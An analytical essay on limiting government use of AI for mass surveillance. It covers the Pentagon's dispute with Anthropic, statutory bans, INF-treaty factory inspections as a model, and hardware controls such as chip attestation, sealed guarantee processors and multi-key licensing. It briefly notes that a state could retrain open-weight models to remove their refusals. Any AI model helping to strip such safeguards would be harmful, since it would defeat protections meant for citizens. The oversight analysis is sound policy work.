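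Replacing Anthropic took about seven months. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked move to other companies' models, including some tuned for military use. By September the Department's chief technology officer said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

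Even if every company refused, the Department could download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on its own computers. Its engineers could retrain the model to remove most refusals, and no supplier would be watching. The government could also hire people to build a model from scratch. Both options would probably give it a weaker system, so a refusal by every leading company would still reduce its gain from breaking its promise. The reduction would be the difference in value between the best model and the best one the government could get without those companies. If surveillance with the best model were worth 100 to a government and surveillance with an open-weight model were worth 85, the refusal would reduce its gain by only 15.

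A supplier with a long lead has more power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and the White House discussed working with the company on it while government lawyers were still defending the ban. The NSA had begun using it, according to news reports. But a long lead gives a government more reason to take control of the company. Hegseth had threatened something close to this under the Defense Production Act, and in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, as Constantin notes.

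A supplier's refusal can inform the public even if it stops nothing. Before February 2026 most Americans had no reason to think about what "any lawful use" would allow. Anthropic's refusal started a public argument about the phrase and led OpenAI to obtain better wording than it had first accepted. Like the whistleblowers Posner and Vermeule recommend, a supplier can warn the public about the terms it is offered, but it is much less able to do so about what happens later on a classified network.

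### Anthropic's own promises

A supplier's promise is no easier to believe than a government's. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause the training of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safety measures for them. It dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while its rivals carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It replaced the commitment with goals it would report on publicly and a narrower willingness to delay in some circumstances.

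This is time inconsistency, the same problem the king had with his loan. Anthropic gave up little by promising to pause in 2023, when its models were far from the thresholds that would require a pause, and the promise helped it win the trust of employees and customers. By 2026 its models were much more capable, and the company might have lost its position by pausing. Anthropic did announce the change and give its reasons, which is better than quietly ignoring the old policy, and its argument about rivals may be correct. But people who had relied on the commitment had no way to hold the company to it.

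That same week Anthropic kept its two limits on military use despite the threat of losing billions. Cost probably explains some of the difference, since a pause would have threatened the whole business, whereas the refusal put some customers at risk and may have attracted others. The government's lawyers cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, though Lin pointed out that her injunction was protecting the company by then. If refusing was good for business, we can infer less from it about what Anthropic would do when refusing would hurt the business.

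The two limits are also less fixed than they sound. Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions at the Department's request, and according to Michael it was willing to consider exceptions to these. Its case against autonomous weapons depends on how reliable AI is today, so the company could reasonably drop that limit once its models improve. Its objection to domestic surveillance is firmer, because it considers it a violation of fundamental rights. But its managers can change their minds or be replaced. Reuters reports that the company is preparing to go public, and future shareholders may want the government's business back.

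### Making the limit the state's own

A contract protects the public only while both parties want to keep it. They can amend it without asking anyone, and a citizen whose messages the government reads usually cannot sue to enforce an agreement between two other parties. Hegseth's January memo changed the terms that officials would seek in every AI contract. A later secretary could issue a memo requiring every contract to ban mass surveillance, and the next secretary could remove that requirement.

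A statute would count as the state's own commitment. If Congress banned federal agencies from using AI to monitor Americans in bulk without individual suspicion, the ban would apply to Claude, its competitors, open-weight models and anything the government built itself, so replacing a supplier would not get around it. Repealing it would take a vote in both houses and, normally, the president's signature. The ban would also meet the government's strongest objection to Anthropic, because elected officials would have set the limit. The clause that started the dispute, "all lawful uses", would no longer include mass surveillance.

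Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat who used to work for the CIA, introduced such a bill in March 2026. Her AI Guardrails Act would bar the Department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons. Congress has not enacted it. The annual defence bill, which already sets rules for the Department, would be the obvious way to pass something similar.

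Slotkin's bill would cover the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, but not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. Those agencies do far more to police Americans, so a commitment not to turn AI against the population would have to include them. The law would also have to define mass surveillance, or officials could argue that analysing purchased records is research, or that it isn't surveillance if only a machine reads a person's file. A definition based on how many people a system examines without a warrant would be harder to evade, but it would also cover tax-fraud detection and disease monitoring. Congress would have to write exceptions for both and keep agencies from stretching those exceptions.

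Under such a law, suppliers would still be useful as witnesses. Congress could require them to keep records of how agencies use their models and give those records to cleared auditors or judges. It could protect companies that refuse unlawful requests. It could also amend Section 4713 so that "manipulate" means deceptive conduct, not limits a company states openly in its contract. That would settle the question dividing Henderson from her colleagues without waiting for the Supreme Court. The Department could still buy from someone else, but it could no longer treat an honest refusal as a threat to national security.

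Some limits on military operations abroad would raise constitutional objections, because the president commands the armed forces. Congress has clearer authority over surveillance at home, which it has regulated since 1978. Enforcement would be harder in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere with the Department's choice of AI during an active conflict, and judges might be just as reluctant to halt a surveillance programme that the president called essential to winning a war. Applying the automatic penalty suggested for Section 702 to a programme's funding would reduce the need for judges to act, because an agency that withheld its records would lose the money and have to ask Congress to restore it.

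## Sealed factories and AI chips: making the forbidden act impossible

Even if a law bans mass surveillance, the computers remain in buildings the government controls, where an agency could break the law unseen. A physical control would make breaking the law very difficult. From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union used one to stop each other from building a class of nuclear missile, and some engineers now want to build similar controls into AI chips.

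### Thirty inspectors at a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Richter reports in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by May 1991. Making sure that nobody was building new ones was harder. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars.

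The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history, describes the solution, which allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the plant, patrol its fence and watch its gate day and night for up to 13 years, but never to go in. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

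The inspectors counted and measured what left the factories. At Votkinsk they checked every railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. The most useful clue was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. The Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure it through the canister. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year. If one canister in ten had held an SS-20, eight random openings would have found at least one about 57 per cent of the time. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The Soviet inspectors there used a measuring tape and a rod until their equipment arrived.

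Each side could still hide a great deal. The Soviets kept everything inside the plant secret, and the Americans did not have to declare a load at Magna unless it was as big as the Pershing II's first stage. The treaty did not count nuclear warheads. Inspectors at one gate could not detect a secret factory elsewhere, so each side relied on its satellites and spies for that.

Even so, both governments had good reason to believe the results. Their own officers took the measurements, and a missile was too big for them to miss. Because the treaty banned every missile of this kind, a single SS-20 in a canister would have proved a violation. In the summer of 1988 inspectors had also visited about 160 bases and other sites, and what they found generally matched the lists the two sides had exchanged. The inspectors reported only facts, and governments judged whether the other side had complied. The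 Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* notes that each side kept an original of the reports.

The arrangement came closest to failing in March 1990. Soviet officials had not yet agreed that CargoScan was ready, and they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar. The Americans watched it for eight days, until the Soviets announced they were taking it away. The Soviets opened the canister when the Americans invoked their right to look inside, but two more railcars left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both sides then spent five days at the plant, and scanning was under way by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

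The Soviet Union had reasons to give way that a government facing only its own citizens would lack. It had its own inspectors in Utah, and it was negotiating a larger arms treaty with the same country. The early years were also an easy test, because the Soviet Union was destroying these missiles ahead of schedule and had little temptation to cheat. The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States and Russia began accusing each other of violations after 2014, Richter writes, they had no jointly collected data to settle the matter. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

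### A gate for a data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar idea to a data centre, whose gate is the cable connecting it to the outside world. The inspector's equipment records a timestamped hash of all traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes completely if anything in the file changes but does not reveal what the file contains. Later the inspector can ask the operator to show that the work it declared accounts for the recorded traffic, without either side having to trust the other's chips.

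Gate inspections would be less effective at a police data centre than at Votkinsk, because an SS-20 missile is too large to smuggle out, while a list of 5,000 dissidents fits on a memory stick. Inspectors would therefore also need some way of knowing what the machines inside were running.

### How a computer can prove what it is running

Remote attestation lets a computer give someone elsewhere evidence of the software it is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the three roles in the standard scheme. The attester is the machine that supplies the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party decides what to do with the result.

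Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100, a widely used AI chip. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware, the software built into it, carries Nvidia's signature. To check what software the machine is running, a verifier sends it a random number, which prevents it from replaying an old answer. The machine returns that number with a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its software, both signed with the secret key. The verifier checks the signature against Nvidia's records and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

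Suppose a city's police may search their camera footage only for people named in warrants, and a court has approved a program that enforces this. The court's computer could request a hash of the program running on the police server every hour. If an officer replaced the program with one that searched for everybody, the hash would no longer match that of the approved program.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell this technology, mainly to reassure cloud customers that the company renting them a computer cannot read their data. It is less secure against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that researchers repeatedly broke an earlier Intel system, SGX, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Ansari also reports that Nvidia's version on the H100 does not cover jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia has said a later generation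 will.

### Public logs of approved software

A matching hash proves only that the machine runs a particular program, so somebody has to have read that program. The operator must enter every version in a public log before using it. Hashes link the log's entries so that nobody can quietly alter or remove an old one, and about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a given version is in a log of a million entries. If the operator also publishes the code, anyone can rebuild the program and check that its hash matches. An agency could then no longer show inspectors one version and run another.

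Apple has used this arrangement since 2024 for the servers that handle some of its phones' AI requests. A phone sends its data only to a server that attests that it is running software listed in the public log.

An intelligence agency would refuse to publish its code, with some justification, but it could publish only the hashes and let cleared auditors read the programs. The public would then at least see when the software changed. Under such a rule, the FBI's filtering tool would have needed an entry in the log.

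For AI, the log would have to cover more than the program, because an agency can repurpose the same model by changing its instructions. Unless the hash includes those instructions and the list of connected databases, it will still match after such a change.

### Chips that block forbidden work

Attestation can reveal a forbidden program but does not stop it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are meant to do both. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor would have access to all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, and could block work that broke its rules.

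If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would wipe the secret key, so the chip could no longer sign evidence. They could also blow tiny fuses that would ruin the chip. The guarantee processor could require new firmware at intervals, perhaps every three months, and stop the chip if none arrived. The designers want everything to be open source so that anyone who relies on it can check it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both purpose-built chips and ways to retrofit existing ones.

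A guarantee processor could limit how much computation goes into training a model, or stop working outside a permitted area. The rule most useful against repression would tie a model to approved machines. A company could give an interior ministry an encrypted copy of a powerful model that only sealed chips could decrypt, and only with the model's safeguards in place. The ministry's engineers could not retrain that model to remove its refusals. They could still do so with any model whose weights anyone can download, because the rule would not cover those models.

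### Three keys out of five

If one minister holds the only key for approving the software and signing the rules, citizens are protected only as long as that minister chooses to protect them. Several proposals therefore divide this authority. For example, a chip would store five people's public keys and start a job only after receiving valid signatures from at least three of them.

Suppose that each keyholder has a 20 per cent chance of being captured, meaning that loyalty, money or threats would lead them to sign whatever the government wants. If each is captured independently of the others, the chance that at least three are is

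10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 5.8 per cent, against 20 per cent for a single keyholder. Requiring more signatures lowers the risk further but makes it easier for lawful work to stall. Suppose also that each keyholder has a 90 per cent chance of being available to sign a legitimate request.

| Signatures required | Chance that abuse is possible | Chance that a legitimate request succeeds |
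|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

Three of five is better than a single keyholder on both counts, which is unusual for a safeguard.

The gain depends on the keyholders being independent. If one official appoints three or more of the five, and they follow that official's lead, the chance of abuse goes back to 20 per cent. If the official appoints only two, the chance is about 10 per cent, and roughly a third of the advantage is lost. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the American privacy board at once, and a scheme in which one person can replace the keyholders would have the same weakness. Shared fear would also undermine independence, because after a terrorist attack all five might sign for the same reason. A government with good surveillance might also find embarrassing information about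 each keyholder and use it to pressure them.

### What exists today

Ansari rated 20 hardware controls by how close they are to use. Physical inspection of data centres is possible now, though it takes a lot of labour. Servers in known places can check a chip's approximate location by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of these servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Attestation is already on the market, but Ansari thinks a version that could resist a state that holds the chips needs more research.

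FlexHEGs are still only a design. Their inventors are confident that some version is feasible, but say that strong physical security could take several years and that early versions may have to compromise. The circuitry need not take up much of the chip. One related design puts 10,000 small off-switches on each chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. That is at most 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

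The larger drawback is the time this would take. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A government that started in 2026 would therefore wait until between about 2032 and 2034. Tamper-evident seals and cameras on existing servers could cover part of the gap. Nobody has built a prototype of the shared-key system, and Ansari lists open questions about it, such as who chooses the keyholders and what happens when one does not answer.

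### The state as host and customer

Inspectors under an arms treaty expect the host state to cheat, but they can go home and report it. In a domestic scheme, the state being inspected also runs the police, so it can delay or arrest inspectors, and its laboratories can spend months trying to break into a seized chip. Ansari argues that the realistic aim is "tamper-evident" hardware, which shows traces of a break-in, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Inspectors would still need to examine the hardware for those traces.

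A state may also control the supply of chips, though most do not. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A country like Hungary would receive its chips with the locks already fitted. The United States could order Nvidia to supply its agencies with chips that have no locks, or to hand over the keys that make attestations believable, which would let the government forge attestations. Petrie and colleagues accept that a state able to make chips could leave an agreement by producing ordinary ones again. The scheme would therefore bind small states more tightly than the two states with the most powerful AI. Inspectors could take sample chips apart and compare them with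 the published design, which would catch a hidden change in the samples but not a separate secret batch.

Hospitals and secret police can use the same chips. A model that looks for tumours in scans and one that looks for faces in a crowd perform much the same arithmetic, and the guarantee processor cannot detect how anyone will use the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same whether the person running it intends to fix them or exploit them. A chip can check that a program is on an approved list, but people still have to decide what belongs on the list.

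Requiring such a list for every hospital's computers would be excessive. A law could instead require one only for machines that government agencies use to process the whole population's data, and forbid agencies to process that data anywhere else. Enforcing that law would require finding undeclared machines.

### Undeclared computers

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a data centre must be to escape notice. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers, which satellites can see. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary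 air conditioning.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Sales records help. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and could probably trace most of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than academics can, but here the agencies might be among those hiding them.

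This matters more for surveillance than for the arms-control agreements that most of this research is about. Those agreements are meant to prevent the training of dangerous models. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

The calls and messages of the 17 million people in the earlier East German example come to 170 billion words a day. If one chip running a small model can read 10,000 words a second, or 864 million a day, about 200 chips could read everything, and they would fit in two containers. Searching for a face takes even less computing. A system that reduces each face to 512 numbers needs about five billion multiplications to compare one face with ten million others, which one AI chip can do in well under a second.

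Chip controls are therefore a poor way to prevent surveillance in general. If developers released their best models only to sealed machines, the controls could still keep those models from a government, but a downloadable model may be good enough to read people's messages.

Locking the data may work better than locking the computers. A phone company or health service could keep its records encrypted and release the keys only to a machine that attested it was running an approved program. An undeclared container of computers could not then read those records, however powerful it was. Some contact-tracing apps similarly limited officials' access by keeping records on people's phones, but here officials could still use the data for approved purposes. Encryption would not protect against what an agency intercepts or photographs itself, and a court order or threat could force the company to release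 the keys. A law that made it a crime to release keys without attestation would at least give the company grounds to refuse.

### A switch that a tyrant could use

A chip that stops when its licence expires gives power to whoever issues the licences. A government that controlled them could quietly shut down the computers of an opposition newspaper or a university by letting a renewal lapse. It could use location checks to find out who owned powerful machines. It could also use attestation against citizens by requiring every phone to prove that it ran an approved messaging app that the police could read. Patell and Guest raise a related worry that making an AI system's behaviour impossible to change could also make bad principles permanent.

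Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that none could use the system for its own political ends. They argue that chips that could only verify, not block, would give states no new coercive power, since a determined state can already build comprehensive surveillance. They add that governments convinced of AI's dangers will impose some oversight anyway, and that the proposed design would be more private and open than the alternatives. Their list of possible rules also includes irrevocably allowing certain workloads.

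The answer is fairly convincing about preventing one state from abusing the system against another. It is much weaker on protecting citizens, because the states in the quorum might all want to watch their own populations. For example, Washington and Beijing could agree on a rule that suited both their security services. Ansari adds that many countries would reject any arrangement that let foreigners switch off their computers.

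A domestic version could avoid much of the danger by applying only to the government. The law would require attestation from government machines that process population data and forbid officials to demand it from private citizens. Any off-switch would go only on those government machines. A government that later wanted to switch off private machines would first have to install switches on them, which would be slow and hard to hide.

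### Who could inspect for citizens

The inspectors at Votkinsk worked for a superpower that could retaliate. Citizens would need someone else to examine the seals, read the code and hold the keys.

A court is an obvious holder of one key, since judges already approve warrants and can order an agency to open its doors. But it would need engineers on its own staff, because a judge cannot tell whether someone has opened a chip, and the American surveillance court has often depended on the agencies to report their own mistakes.

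Opposition parties have the strongest motive to inspect, because they are among the most likely targets. In many countries their agents already watch officials count votes. A governing party that expects to lose an election some day also has a reason to let them in, since it will want the same right in opposition. This shared interest is the nearest domestic equivalent to having inspectors at both Votkinsk and Magna, but it disappears when the governing party thinks it will never lose. To address the government's concern that politicians leak, party inspectors could do much of the work without seeing any secrets, as the Americans did outside the Soviet plant. They could compare hashes with the log and check that the seals were intact.

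Foreign inspectors are harder to intimidate than domestic ones, and their governments can impose penalties. Yet few states would let a rival near their security services' computers, and an inspecting government might overlook abuses in return for something it wanted more. It might also bargain only for its own citizens, as the Europeans did when they won a court to review their complaints about US surveillance, which Americans cannot use.

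Universities have people who can take chips apart and rebuild published software to check its hash, but they usually depend on the state for money and have no right to enter a secret site. Several universities, including some abroad, could examine the same batch of sample chips without site access, and a government would find it hard to pressure them all.

There must also be a consequence when the government turns these inspectors away. In March 1990 the Americans could examine the railcars by hand and protest, but they could not stop the railcars from leaving unscanned. A sealed chip could stop working unless three of the five keyholders renewed its licence every three months, and keyholders could refuse to sign until the inspectors had been inside. An agency that shut the inspectors out would soon lose the system. The rule would have to apply only to machines that process the whole population's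 data, so that a dispute over access to a police building could not shut down a hospital's computers.
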